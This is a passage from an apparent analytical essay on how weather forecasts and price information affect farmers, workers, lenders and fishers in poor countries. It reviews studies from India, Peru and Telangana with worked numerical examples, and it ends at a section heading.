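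Farmers in three villages in northern China already knew crop prices from television, neighbours and a government adviser who visited the village, and the state guaranteed a minimum price for wheat. But many of them paid about 3 yuan ($0.42) a month for weather forecasts by text message. One farmer compared the texts with the national and local forecasts on television, and estimated that his combined forecast was 70% reliable. He valued the texts because he could act on them immediately and the other forecasts were not accurate or local enough. This is close to what the second view predicts, although Burrell and Oreglia do not measure whether the forecasts raised anyone's income.

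### Forecasts in rich and poor countries

If people with little information gain most from receiving it, people in poor countries should have a lot to gain from better weather forecasts. Linsenmeier and Shrader (2023), in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, examine short-term temperature forecasts around the world. On average, a seven-day forecast in a high-income country is more accurate than a one-day forecast in a low-income country. Accuracy has improved steadily since 1985, especially in the 1990s, but the gap has persisted.

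The gap exists partly because weather is inherently harder to predict in some regions than in others. Another cause is that poorer countries have fewer weather stations and launch fewer radiosondes, the instruments that balloons carry through the atmosphere, and the equipment they do have reports less often. A later version of *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* adds that low-income countries seem less able to issue official local forecasts. More stations and balloons could therefore close part of the gap, but not necessarily all.

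Farmers often need to know more about rain than about temperature. The Innovation Commission (2025) gives the example of farmers who depend on rain and must decide when to plant. Those who plant just after the rains begin usually get a longer season and a bigger harvest, but a dry spell after planting can kill the seed. Rethink Priorities' *Better Weather Forecasting* estimates that 260–305 million small farms in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa stand to benefit most from better forecasts. It identifies medium-range and seasonal forecasts of both rain and temperature as the most important for them. The gap in accuracy between rich and poor countries could be quite different for these forecasts, because seasonal forecasts are generally more skilful in the tropics, where many poor countries are.

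Global averages can hide whether poor countries are catching up. GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, beat physics-based forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures, according to the Innovation Commission. But *SAFE* (2025) argues that a score averaged over the Earth ignores where people live. The project's software scores a model separately by country, region and income level.

If forecasts are right 90% of the time in a rich country and 60% in a poor one, farmers like A, who can finance cotton, earn an average of 141 in the first and 114 in the second. Catching up fully would therefore add 27 to the average income of each such farmer in the poor country. But an equal improvement in both countries may help the rich one more. Going from 80% to 90% adds 9 to a farmer's average income, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 4, because forecasts that are less than about 56% accurate are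 worth nothing to these farmers.

Linsenmeier and Shrader warn that unequal forecast accuracy can worsen economic inequality between places. Closing the accuracy gap would help with that, but it could still widen inequality within a poor country. A large farm there can pay for a private forecast, but private forecasts are also less accurate where few weather stations and balloons supply data. If the large farm's private forecast is inaccurate, a better public one will give new information to rich and poor farmers alike, and those who can afford to switch crops will gain most.

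## The view that markets decide who gains

A farm labourer with no land cannot switch crops after a drought forecast. But the labourer's wage depends on how much landowners plant and how many other workers stay in the village, and both may change once people hear the forecast. Crop prices, loans and insurance can change for the same reason. People who hold the third view therefore think that access to a forecast and the means to act on it only partly determine who gains. In the earlier example, farmer B lost 5 when other farmers switched to millet and pushed down its price, although B had changed nothing.

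### When a forecast prevents insurance

Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) makes the classic argument that public information can be worthless to society, even if markets are perfect and cost nothing to use.

Suppose wet and dry seasons are equally likely. One farmer works a hillside and earns 200 in a wet season and 0 in a dry one. Another works low ground that floods, and earns 0 in a wet season and 200 in a dry one. Before either knows what the season will be, they agree to split their earnings equally, so each gets 100 every year. This is risk pooling, which means sharing losses among people who do not yet know who will suffer them.

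Suppose a weather service publishes a perfect forecast before the two farmers can agree to share. If it predicts a wet season, the hillside farmer has no reason to share. One farmer ends up with 200 and the other with 0.

Each farmer still averages 100 over many seasons, so only farmers who dislike risk are worse off. Suppose a farmer's satisfaction rises with the square root of income, a common way to describe a moderate dislike of risk. An even chance of 200 or 0 is then only as good to that farmer as a certain 50.

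An imperfect forecast does some of the same damage. After a "wet" forecast that is right 90% of the time, the hillside crop is worth 180 on average and the other crop 20. The farmers can still agree that one will take 180 and the other 20 whatever the weather, but it is too late to agree on 100 each.

| Forecast before they can agree | Favoured farmer gets | Other farmer gets | Equally good certain income |
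| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Right 70% of the time | 140 | 60 | 96 |
| Right 90% of the time | 180 | 20 | 80 |
| Always right | 200 | 0 | 50 |

The forecast does harm only because it comes before the farmers sign their agreement. If they had signed first, each would still have 100 after the forecast. The forecast would do no good either, because neither can grow anything else. Hirshleifer asked how much a community of identical people should pay an outsider to tell them all what the future held, and answered "NONE". A blogger who quotes the passage in *social value of homo economicus* (2009) objects that this goes against common sense. The objection is fair for most farmers, who can change something about how they farm, but Hirshleifer's answer applies only to people who can't.

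Someone who learns before everyone else whether the season will be wet can still profit. If wet and dry seasons are equally likely, a promise to pay 100 in a wet season sells for about 50. Someone who secretly knows the season will be wet can buy that promise and make about 50 at the seller's expense, without anyone growing more food.

Early knowledge of India's official monsoon forecasts would probably be valuable in this way. *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2019) looked at ten of these forecasts from 2013 to 2017. A leading Indian share index rose an average of 0.8% the day after an optimistic forecast and fell 0.6% after a pessimistic one, even though the index includes no farms or crop processors.

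### When production gains outweigh the lost insurance

Suppose instead that a perfect forecast lets the farmer whose crop would fail plant something else and earn $c$. With the same dislike of risk, both farmers prefer the forecast to their old agreement if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{200}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{c}>\sqrt{100},$$

which is true when $c$ is above about 34. Total income then rises from 200 to 234, so the forecast has to raise production by about 17% to make up for the lost insurance. Farmers who dislike risk more would need a larger increase.

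If only one of them can switch, the other bears the whole loss. Suppose the low-ground farmer can earn 100 from a second crop in a wet season, and the hillside farmer has no alternative in a dry one. The forecast gives the low-ground farmer an even chance of 200 or 100, which is as good as a certain 146. The hillside farmer, who cannot act on the forecast, ends up worse off in absolute terms, going from a certain 100 to a gamble worth 50.

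Both farmers do best if they agree on payments before they hear the forecast. Suppose $c$ is 34 for both, and each promises to pay the other 100 when the weather favours the payer's own crop. Each then has 100 in a good season and 134 in a bad one. The payment should depend on the rain, not the harvest, so that a farmer who expects the main crop to fail still has a reason to plant something else.

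Insurers face the same problem of timing. If a policy pays 100 in a dry season, and a dry season has a 50% chance, the insurer pays 50 on average. After a "dry" forecast that is right 90% of the time, the average payout rises to 90.

Rosenzweig and Udry argue that a perfect forecast is better than perfect insurance because it lets farmers choose the best crop for the coming season and earn more on average, while insured farmers still have to plant without knowing what the season will be like. They also note that administrative costs make unsubsidised insurance unaffordable for most rural people in poor countries. If few people have insurance, a forecast can destroy less of it. But they go too far in saying that a perfect forecast eliminates weather risk. A farmer who learns in June that a drought is coming can limit the damage, but will probably still have a bad year.

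### Wages in Indian villages

In *Rainfall Forecasts, Weather and Wages over the Agricultural Production Cycle*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2014) studied people who depend on wages. At the end of June, the India Meteorological Department forecasts how much rain will fall from July to September. Farmers then decide how much to invest in planting, and landless workers decide whether to leave the village for work.

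A forecast of good rain affects planting wages in two ways. Farmers want to plant more, so they need more workers. But workers expect better pay at harvest, so fewer of them leave. If enough stay, planting wages fall. If the rain then fails, there is little to harvest and more people looking for work, so harvest wages drop further than they would have without a forecast.

Suppose a worker can earn 105 in the city. Staying in the village pays 130 if the rain is good and 70 if it is bad, which averages 100 at even odds, so the worker leaves. A forecast that gives a 70% chance of good rain raises that average to 112, so the worker stays, and so do others. If the rain then fails, the extra competition might push the harvest wage down from 70 to 60. The worker has lost 45 by staying, and a neighbour who could never have left loses 10 without hearing the forecast. After a pessimistic forecast,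 the neighbour may gain because other workers leave.

Rosenzweig and Udry found this pattern for migration in six villages. When the forecast was wetter by one standard deviation, the share of workers who left in July and early August fell by 0.7 percentage points, from a base of 9%. Among men it fell by 1.1 points, from a base of 16%, and among women it hardly changed. In district records for 2005–2010, planting wages fell by about 2%. But the department issued forecasts for only four regions, so the 387 wage observations cover at most 24 different forecasts, and the wage estimate is probably less certain than it looks.

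The 2014 evidence on harvest wages is weaker. In seasons with below-average rain, harvest wages were less than 0.1% lower when the forecast was four points wetter, while in other seasons they were about 0.4% higher. This small difference may not be an effect of the forecast. Rosenzweig and Udry multiplied the forecast by one in seasons with below-average rain and by zero in others, and they list no separate effect for the below-average seasons themselves. Since the forecasts averaged 95% of normal rain and varied little, the difference may be mostly due to poor rain lowering wages.

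Their 2019 paper has a better test, because it estimates the effects of rain and of the forecast separately as well as together. In villages where the forecasts had some accuracy, harvest wages depended more on the rain after an optimistic forecast than after a pessimistic one, as the theory predicts.

Ordinary rain insurance would not fully protect workers from this risk, because it pays the same amount for a given shortage of rain whether or not a good forecast had persuaded people to stay. Rosenzweig and Udry say that "forecast insurance" is missing, and that India's rural employment guarantee, which offers public work at a set wage, partly provides it. But the guarantee also gives people a reason to stay in the village when the forecast is bad. In the 2019 village data, a guaranteed wage one standard deviation higher lowered the market wage at planting by almost 3.7% after a pessimistic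 forecast.

### How farmers and workers share the gain

The 2019 paper also estimates what accurate forecasts are worth to farmers and to workers. Forecasts had some accuracy in only 39 of 97 districts, and farmers seem to have known where to trust them. A pessimistic forecast reduced spending on planting by more than 18% in villages where forecasts had some accuracy, but by only 4.4% where they had little.

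Where forecasts were more accurate, a correct forecast raised farm profits by 11.5% in seasons with rain half a standard deviation above or below average. A wrong forecast cost farmers the same amount, so they gain overall only if forecasts are right more than half the time. Rosenzweig and Udry calculate that if forecasts were as accurate across India as in these villages, a correct one would be worth 29.1 billion rupees to the country's 118.7 million farmers and 61 million rupees to its 105 million casual workers. That is about 245 rupees per farmer and 0.6 rupees per worker.

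The workers' figure is small because it includes only the gains from better decisions about when to leave the village. The forecast changed this decision for 2.35% of workers, who gained an average of 25 rupees each. Rosenzweig and Udry found a much larger response in a national survey, where a bad forecast raised migration by 20 percentage points in districts where forecasts were of average accuracy. But even if 20% of workers each gained 25 rupees, the total would be 525 million rupees, less than 2% of what farmers gain.

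Rosenzweig and Udry call the 61 million rupees a lower bound, since more workers would respond to better forecasts. But it leaves out changes in wages, which could matter far more. At the average planting wage in their 2014 data, about 72 rupees a day, a 1% change over 60 days of work would change the earnings of 105 million workers by 4.5 billion rupees in total. That is more than 70 times the figure for migration, and most of it would be a transfer between workers and the farmers who employ them.

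It's unclear which way the transfer would go. In the village data, planting wages were 5.7% higher after a pessimistic forecast, but in the national survey they were 2.1% lower in districts where forecasts had some accuracy. Gains in some years may also cancel out losses in others. So the 2019 paper gives good evidence that landowners gain from accurate forecasts, but it does not show whether workers as a group gain or lose.

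### Do lenders withdraw credit?

The claim that banks lend less after a bad forecast rested on thin evidence from Zimbabwe and better but incomplete evidence from Brazil. *Financial Institutions and Climate Shocks* (Cisneros, Hinostroza and Vidaházy, 2025), a working paper from Peru's central bank, tested how lenders respond to El Niño forecasts. It used monthly records of loans to firms from 2011 to 2019, covering a 10% sample of borrowing firms and 61 lenders.

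They looked at how much forecasters had revised the probability of El Niño over the previous six months. In January 2015, for example, forecasters gave a 47% chance of El Niño for July–September. By July they gave 100%, a revision of 53 points.

During El Niño episodes, an upward revision of 10 points raised monthly credit growth by about 0.005 percentage points, compared with a typical monthly change of 0.06. Cisneros and colleagues put the extra lending at 54 million soles a month. The same revision raised lenders' capital ratios by 1.1 percentage points, from an average of about 18%. This ratio is shareholders' money divided by the lender's risk-weighted assets, and a higher one leaves more room to absorb losses. Natural disasters themselves had no clear effect on lending or capital.

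These results suggest that lenders prepared for El Niño by strengthening their finances, without cutting credit. Lending and capital ratios do not usually rise together. Cisneros and colleagues suggest that lenders may have held more cash or received more money from foreign owners. Finance companies, which are smaller than banks and make riskier loans, account for most of the effect on lending.

But the method would miss a cut in lending that every lender in Peru made by the same proportion after a bad forecast, because it only compares different lenders in the same province and month, and each lender across provinces. For the same reason, the estimate of 54 million soles in extra lending is less certain than it looks.

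The data also include few people like those in the older accounts. Only about 2.5% of the sampled firms are known to work in farming, forestry or fishing, although the records give no sector for about a quarter. The data exclude loans to households. The study measures growth in existing loans, so it cannot show whether lenders turned away farmers seeking a first loan before planting. It is some evidence against the idea that lenders always pull back, but it does not establish what happened to small farmers in Zimbabwe or Brazil.

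Credit may also have moved between places. During El Niño, lenders with more of their loans in disaster-hit provinces responded to upward revisions by lending more elsewhere. Cisneros and colleagues interpret this as an attempt by the lenders to reduce their exposure. But lenders that dominated the market in disaster-hit provinces slowed their lending elsewhere. A borrower's chances of getting a loan could therefore depend on what was happening to the lender's other customers elsewhere in the country.

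### Peru's fishery in 2026

The 2026 El Niño has affected jobs, prices and credit in Peru's fishing industry, but as in 1997–98, it is hard to separate the effects of the forecast from those of El Niño itself. After cancelling the main anchovy season in August, the government ruled out a second one in October. According to Gestión's *Produce descarta segunda temporada de pesca de anchoveta* (2026), a survey had found 28% less anchovy than in the summer, and 79% of the fish were juveniles. So the government was responding largely to measurements of the existing stock, and might have made the same decision without a forecast.

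Large companies can save money in ways that reduce other people's income. SeafoodSource reports that Exalmar, the company with the interest-only loan, has halted maintenance and other operating spending worth almost $20 million a year. That helps it survive, but its suppliers and contractors may lose work.

Estimates of the job losses vary widely. Crónica Viva's *ADEX advierte que exportaciones pesqueras de Perú cerrarán 2026 «en rojo»* (2026) reports a warning from the exporters' association that the stoppage could put about 80,000 jobs at risk. The association was asking for financial support at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger. According to SeafoodSource, when the government cancelled the first season of 2023, the industry lost about 1,500 jobs a month from April to September, or roughly 9,000 in total.

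Some fishers could catch other species. A scientist interviewed by Grist had worried that the giant squid fishery, which normally yields about half a million tons a year, might collapse. Instead, the catch had reached 700,000 tonnes by October, according to Gestión's *El Niño causa gran caída en pesca de anchoveta en Perú* (2026). Squid exports rose 56% by volume from January to August, but lower world prices limited exporters' earnings.

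Switching was harder for Tomás Hurtado, a small-scale fisher from Lima interviewed in Xinhua's *Fenómeno El Niño afecta actividad pesquera en Perú, confirman autoridades y pescadores* (2026). He said small-scale fishers lacked the right nets for the warm-water fish that had arrived and did not know the habits of these fish. Sea lions were also tearing the fishers' existing nets, which cost 600 soles each.

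In November the government approved payments of 1,500 soles each for 60,000 small-scale fishers, to arrive in December and February, according to Rosales Diaz (2026), in *Gobierno aprueba bono de S/ 1,500 para 60,000 pescadores artesanales*. That would pay for two and a half of Hurtado's nets. About 20,000 workers in industrial fishing are to get access to credit instead. Gestión's *Destinan S/ 61.5 millones para bonos a trabajadores del sector pesquero* (2026) explains that the scheme will cover part of the lenders' risk. The workers will still have to repay the loans, and they may not know when they will fish again. Peru's deputy fisheries minister was waiting for new information in mid-December before planning the 2027 season, according to Azurín (2026), in *El Niño “hundirá” la pesca*.

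## Do poor farmers lack the forecast or the means to use it?

If a poor farmer lacks only information, a free and accurate forecast should change what the farmer plants and leave the farmer better off, but it should change nothing if the farmer lacks the means to act on it. An experiment can therefore test the first two views against each other.

But a finding of no effect would be hard to interpret, because farmers may ignore a forecast if they cannot afford to respond, do not trust it, or already expected what it predicts. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials, lists distrust and shortages of land, labour and credit as reasons forecasts might do little in poorer countries. It describes a 2022 trial in the Indian state of Telangana that largely separated these explanations.

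### The Telangana trial

In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. They offered farmers a seasonal forecast in 100 villages, insurance against a late monsoon in 50, and neither in the remaining 100, the control group. They surveyed 1,240 households, about five in each village. Almost everyone who wanted the forecast or the insurance got it free, and more than 85% of households accepted.

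The forecast, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, gave about 40 days' notice of the dates when the monsoon was likely to reach Telangana. It had been right to within a week in each of the previous ten years, and in 37 of the previous 50. India's official forecast comes only two weeks ahead and is for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, the timing of which is almost unrelated to when it reaches Telangana.

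A late monsoon shortens the growing season. Burlig and colleagues estimate from Indian records that a three-week delay lowers rice yields by 2–3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2–8.6%, even if total rainfall is the same. Farmers who expect early rain should therefore plant more, especially cotton.

Before sharing the forecast, interviewers measured each farmer's beliefs about when the monsoon would start. They gave the farmer ten beans to spread across a row of two-week periods, with more beans on the periods that seemed more likely. Some farmers expected the monsoon four weeks earlier than others, and nearly half of the variation was between people in the same village.

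The forecast was for 11–19 June, about average, and it proved correct. It was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain, good news for those who had expected late rain, and no surprise to the rest. The forecast had almost no average effect on investment, because some farmers invested more and others less. A researcher who had not asked farmers when they expected rain might have concluded that they could not use the forecast.

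### How farmers responded

By early June, farmers in the control villages were wrong about the start of the monsoon by about ten days on average. The forecast cut this error by 26%, to about seven days. Farmers who received it expected a start date between the forecast and what they would otherwise have believed.

The table compares farmers who were offered the forecast with control farmers who had similar prior beliefs.

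| Effect of the forecast | Expected early rain | Expected average rain | Expected late rain | Control average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land cultivated (hectares) | −0.48 | −0.07 | +0.44 | 2.12 |
| Grew a cash crop (percentage points) | +1.5 | +4.5 | +17.1 | 51% |
| Spending on inputs | −$130 | −$57 | +$442 | $1,443 |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 | $971 |
| Farm profit, households without flood or storm losses | −$341 | −$96 | +$498 | $1,053 |
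| Non-farm business profit | +$80 | +$17 | −$44 | $166 |

The evidence is strongest for three of these changes. Farmers who had expected early rain farmed 22% less land, while those who had expected late rain spent 31% more on inputs and were much more likely to grow a cash crop. All three results hold after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The effects on profits are much less certain.

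The change in cash crops suggests that pessimism about the rain, rather than poverty, had been holding some farmers back. In the control villages, farmers who expected late rain were 17 percentage points less likely to grow a cash crop than those who expected early rain. Among farmers who expected late rain, the forecast raised the share growing a cash crop by 17 points, enough to close that gap. These farmers also spent an extra $442 on inputs and did not report borrowing more to pay for them.

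But these farmers already had some means to act. In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, an earlier version of the paper, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) explain that Telangana's government gave farmers 5,000 rupees for every acre they planted each season, and access to credit for seed and fertiliser. For the average control household, the cash would come to about $320, or more than a fifth of what it spent on inputs. Almost half of the control households had taken a farm loan in the past year. These farmers are more like farmer A in the earlier example than farmer B, who could not finance cotton at all.

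So the trial is good evidence against the claim that small farmers in general cannot use seasonal forecasts, but much weaker evidence about farmers with no cash or credit.

### Lower farm profits and better-off households

Farmers who received bad news earned about $400 less from farming, but Burlig and colleagues conclude that the forecast left them better off. This is possible if they put the money and time they saved to better use.

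Suppose a farmer who expects early rain plans to spend 60 on an extra field, which would return 100 after early rain but only 70 after average rain. Spending the 60 on stock for a roadside shop would return 80. If the farmer learns that the rain will be average, the shop is the better choice. Farm profit is then 10 lower than if the farmer had planted the field, but total profit is 10 higher.

The results partly fit this story. Among households that had expected early rain, those that got the forecast were 6 percentage points more likely to run a business than similar households in the control group (14% of all control households ran one), and they earned $80 more from business. Either difference could easily be due to chance. The households that got the forecast also owed about $450 less.

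However, the extra business income is much less than the lost farm profit. These households also earned $114 less from wages, so the three estimates imply that their income fell by about $435. It is hard to see how they could have paid off so much debt with less income.

The timing of the survey may be part of the explanation. Interviewers returned around harvest, when many farmers had not yet sold their crops. Control farmers who had planted more would still have owed money for seed and labour, and would not yet have been paid for the larger harvest. If so, some of the apparent gain from the forecast would have disappeared once everyone had sold.

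The evidence that the forecast made farmers as a whole better off is also fairly weak. Food consumption rose by $0.87 per person over 30 days, or 7%. This result is statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for testing five measures of welfare. Total consumption, which also includes items such as clothing, medicine, tobacco and alcohol, was about $1 lower in the forecast villages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

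An index that combines the five measures rose by 0.06 standard deviations, and the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the forecast did nothing was just under 5%. The researchers added the index after writing their analysis plan. They note that emergency loans raised welfare by 0.02 standard deviations in a study in Bangladesh, that irrigation raised it by 0.11 in a study in Rwanda, and that a forecast costs much less than either. But those studies took place in other countries, so the comparison does not show whether Telangana's farmers needed a forecast more than a loan.

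### How floods blurred the results

Heavy flooding hit Telangana in July, after farmers had planted. It was about equally common in the forecast and control villages, but farmers who had responded to good news had more to lose. They had spent $442 more than similar control farmers, but their harvest was worth only an estimated $390 more.

The 46% of households that reported no losses from floods or storms had results closer to what the researchers expected. Among those who had expected late rain, the forecast raised output by 57% and profit by $498. But the profit estimate has a standard error of $518, so the true effect on profit could be zero or negative.

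This comparison was not in the original plan, and it may make the forecast look better than it was. It leaves out everyone who reported a loss, and a farmer who plants more land is more likely to have some of it flooded. The exclusion may therefore remove more of the unlucky farmers from the group that expanded.

The flood also shows why following a correct forecast can be risky for a poor household. The forecast was right about when the rain would start, but it did not cover floods. A household that spends its savings on a bigger crop needs some way to get through the year if the crop fails for another reason.

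### What the insurance group shows

The insurance was meant to give farmers money in a bad year. It paid up to about $190 if the monsoon arrived at least 15 days late. It gave farmers no new information about the season.

When offered insurance, farmers who expected early rain spent $481 more on inputs and those who expected average rain spent $318 more, but those who expected late rain did not spend more. The forecast had almost the opposite effect, leading farmers who expected late rain to expand and those who expected early rain to cut back.

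These results suggest that what farmers lacked depended on what they expected from the season. Optimists already thought planting more would pay, and insurance made it safer to try. Pessimists mostly needed a reason to think the season would be worth investing in.

Households offered insurance were also 18 percentage points more likely to have taken a loan in the past year than those in the control group, where 50% had done so. Many of them could evidently borrow already but had not thought it worth the risk. They lacked protection against a bad season, which a count of loans or bank branches would not show.

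The insurance did not measurably improve welfare, and insured households had about $400 less in savings after subtracting debts. They may have been unlucky, because they reported storm damage much more often than the control group. Insurance encouraged the optimists to plant more and the forecast encouraged them to plant less, but no village received both offers, so the trial cannot show how insured farmers would have used a forecast.

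### Did poorer farmers gain more?

A finding in the 2024 version of the paper would support the second view. Burlig and colleagues used machine learning to predict whose profits the forecast would raise most, based on information about each farmer from before the trial. The farmers with the largest predicted gains seemed to be worse off to begin with, and the researchers suggested that forecasts might be "a pro-poor approach" to climate adaptation.

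The October 2025 revision does not include this result. It reports how effects varied with farmers' prior beliefs, their confidence in those beliefs, their dislike of risk and how much they would pay for the forecast, but not how effects varied with wealth, land, irrigation or access to credit.

There are good reasons not to rely on the 2024 finding. Even before the researchers looked for differences between richer and poorer farmers, their estimates of the effect on profit had standard errors of $530 to $602, compared with average profits of $1,365. The revision also calculates profit differently, valuing crops at typical prices for the district instead of the village, and average profit is now $971. The estimated loss for farmers who got bad news shrank from $1,225 to $401. Average spending on seed fell from $434 to $7, which seems too low for a two-hectare farm, so the new figures may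 also have problems.

Even if the finding is right, the farmers whose profits rose most may not be those who benefited most. A farmer who gave up a field to run a shop would count as having lost profit. In the 2024 analysis, the farmers with the largest predicted gains also expanded their land more than others, so even if they were poor, they could get more land to farm.

The 2025 figures on land are also inconclusive. Across the forecast and control groups, farmers who expected early rain had about 2.9 hectares on average, and those who expected late rain had about 2.1. Those with less land increased their investment more, but the welfare index rose more for those with more land, by 0.14 standard deviations compared with 0.05. The difference between the two welfare gains could easily be due to chance.

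The sample also limits what the trial can show about the poor. The researchers chose farmers in two districts and left out heavily irrigated villages. The average household in the study had about 2.5 hectares, while the average farm in Telangana has 1 hectare. The paper does not mention tenants or landless workers when describing its sample, and it reports no results for either group. Many of the households did some paid work, but they also had farms.

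About five households in each village took part, out of roughly 450 farmers. A forecast that reaches so few people will hardly affect local wages or crop prices, so the trial could not measure these effects, which matter most to people without land.

Farmers' bids are a poor guide to who needed the forecast. On average, farmers were willing to pay only $1.08 for it and $1.29 for the insurance. But a farmer might expect to hear the forecast from a neighbour, and one who is short of cash will bid little even for something useful.

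### When the forecast is less accurate or covers fewer days

The Telangana forecast was unusually accurate, so farmers elsewhere may respond less to forecasts even if they have the same means. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019) found that farmers responded less where India's official rainfall forecasts were less accurate. Their 2014 paper, *Forecasting Profitability*, reported the same pattern in survey data from six villages for 2005–2011 and among 2,219 farmers across India.

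A weak response to a forecast does not prove that farmers lack the means to use it. In the earlier example, farmers A and B would both ignore a forecast that was right only half the time, but only B lacks the means to act on a better one.

In Rosenzweig and Udry's model, better forecasts raise average profits in two ways. Farmers can match their choices to the season, and those who dislike risk invest more on average because they face less uncertainty. The model also predicts that farmers with more irrigation will respond less to forecasts, since their crops depend less on rain.

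Rosenzweig and Udry also estimated how much farmers would earn by investing more. They looked at how profits changed when farmers adjusted their investment in response to the forecast, because farmers who invest more may also have better soil, which would distort a simple comparison between farmers. In the six villages, higher investment raised profits across the observed range of rainfall, although by very different amounts in wet and dry seasons. They concluded that farmers there invested far too little.

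This method assumes that, for a given amount of rain, the forecast affects profits only by changing what the farmer invests. Their other work gives a reason to doubt this, since forecasts can also change the wages farmers pay. The model also assumes that farmers can borrow and save freely, so only fear of a bad season holds investment down. A shortage of credit could also keep investment low, and better forecasts would then do less to raise it.

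Farmers need fewer resources to act on short-range forecasts. Fosu and colleagues in Ghana and Yegbemey and colleagues in Benin have studied these forecasts, which Burlig and colleagues say allow only small adjustments. For example, a farmer who hears that heavy rain is likely tomorrow can wait before spreading fertiliser, usually at little cost. If such a forecast raises incomes in a trial, that is good evidence that farmers lacked information. But it is weak evidence on whether they could afford to change crops or leave a field unplanted. Farmers still need some means to use short-range forecasts, since knowing when to spread fertiliser doesn't help a farmer who has none.

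### A trial that could settle the question

To find out what poor farmers lack, researchers would need to randomly assign villages to get a forecast, the means to use it, both or neither. In the earlier example, suppose the forecast is 90% accurate and the means is a loan that costs 10 whenever the farmer plants cotton. The table gives the average income they might find in each of the four groups.

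| What the farmer lacks | Neither | Forecast only | Loan only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the forecast | 110 | 141 | 110 | 141 |
| Only the loan | 100 | 100 | 136 | 136 |
| The forecast and the loan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 136 |

A farmer who lacks only the loan already has an equally good private forecast, so the public one adds nothing. The bottom row shows farmer B from the earlier example, who would gain 36 only in the group that got both the forecast and the loan.

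The researchers would also need to report results by initial wealth. Suppose half the farmers are richer and lack only the forecast, while the other half are poor and lack both the forecast and the means to use it. Average income would be 105 with neither offer and 120.5 with the forecast alone. The forecast would appear to work, even though the poor half had gained nothing.

Such a trial should include tenants and landless workers and offer them means that suit their situation, since a loan for seed is of little use to a worker with no field. The researchers should also measure prior beliefs, as in Telangana, because farmers who already expect what the forecast predicts have little reason to change their plans. The trial should run for several seasons, since a single flood can hide the effect of good decisions.

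A trial to test whether the two offers work better together would need to be large. The Telangana trial compared 100 forecast villages with 100 control villages, and the standard error on its welfare index was about 0.03 standard deviations. Suppose that giving farmers both offers raised welfare by 0.06 standard deviations more than the sum of their separate effects, which is as much as the forecast alone seemed to raise it. A trial with 100 villages in each of the four groups would detect this extra gain only about 30% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the trial would need about 400 villages per group, and more to compare rich and poor farmers.

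The Telangana project may come closest to this design. *The value of forecasts*, a project page from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, describes a plan to test combinations of forecasts and insurance to see whether each makes the other more useful. In the published results, no group received both. Those results cover what the researchers call the first year of the experiment, so later results could fill the gap. But insurance is only one of the means that poor farmers may lack.

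Probably no one had published the full four-group test for seasonal forecasts by October 2025. At that point, Burlig and colleagues knew of only one other paper on the effects of long-range forecasts in poorer countries, Rosenzweig and Udry's 2019 study, which was not a randomised trial. They do not mention *Forecasting Profitability*, so their search was not exhaustive, but they would probably have known about a large experiment on the same question.

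Villages without a forecast may soon be hard to find in India. J-PAL reports that the Telangana results have helped inform government decisions to send these forecasts to more farmers. Researchers could still randomly offer cash or credit to people who already receive a forecast. That would show whether the money helped them, but not whether having the forecast made it help more.

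## Does better price information reach the farmer who sells?

After the harvest, a farmer has to decide whom to sell to, when, and at what price. Current price reports show what the crop would fetch elsewhere. A price forecast estimates what it will fetch later, which can help the farmer choose a crop or decide whether to store the harvest.

Most experiments have tested the effect of telling farmers current prices. They measure whether better-informed farmers get a better deal. This matters for forecasts too, because a farmer who hears a forecast still has to bargain with the same buyers. But these experiments can't show whether farmers would plant or store differently after a forecast, or trust one that is sometimes wrong.

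### Potatoes in West Bengal

Potato farmers in the Indian state of West Bengal sell more than 90% of their marketed crop to traders in their own village. The traders resell the potatoes at wholesale markets about 8 kilometres away. Farmers almost never sell there themselves, because wholesale buyers don't think it is worth negotiating with strangers over small lots. A farmer who turns down the village traders can sell to a different trader at a small local market about 5 kilometres away.

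In *Asymmetric Information and Middleman Margins* (2018), Mitra, Mookherjee and colleagues found that village traders in 2008 paid an average of 2.16 rupees a kilogram for potatoes when the wholesale price was 4.82. After subtracting estimated costs of transport, handling and storage, they put the traders' margin at no less than 28–38% of the wholesale price. That margin also has to cover the trader's time and capital, but few people can enter the business and compete it away. Traders said that starting out took years of apprenticeship and about 50,000 rupees, when the average loan for planting potatoes was about 8,000.

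The prices farmers received also barely moved with wholesale prices, so pass-through, the share of a price change that reaches another market, was low. When the city price rose by 1 rupee, the wholesale price rose by 0.81 rupees across the years studied, but the price farmers received in 2008 rose by only 0.02 rupees, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Farmers knew little about the wholesale market. Nearly half said the trader they sold to was their only source of wholesale prices. When interviewers asked for the "market price", farmers gave an average of 2.57 rupees, almost exactly what they would have received at the small local market.

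Mitra and colleagues randomly divided 72 villages into three groups of 24. In one group, callers phoned four farmers in each village every day with the previous day's wholesale price. In another, a shopkeeper posted the price in three public places. The third group got no information. The service ran from January to November 2008, and the analysis covers 1,545 farmers.

On average, the information did not measurably change how much farmers sold or what they were paid, but it made their prices follow the wholesale market more closely. In villages where some farmers got calls, their neighbours' estimated prices were 9% lower than in villages without information when the wholesale price was low (at the 10th percentile), and 12% higher when it was high (at the 90th). The neighbours also sold 28% less when the price was low. They seem to have sold more when it was high, but that difference could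 be due to chance.

The trial covered only one year, and wholesale prices in 2008 were lower than usual. If price information hurts farmers when prices are low and helps them when prices are high, a trial in a year with higher prices might have found a gain.

### Why knowing the price may not help

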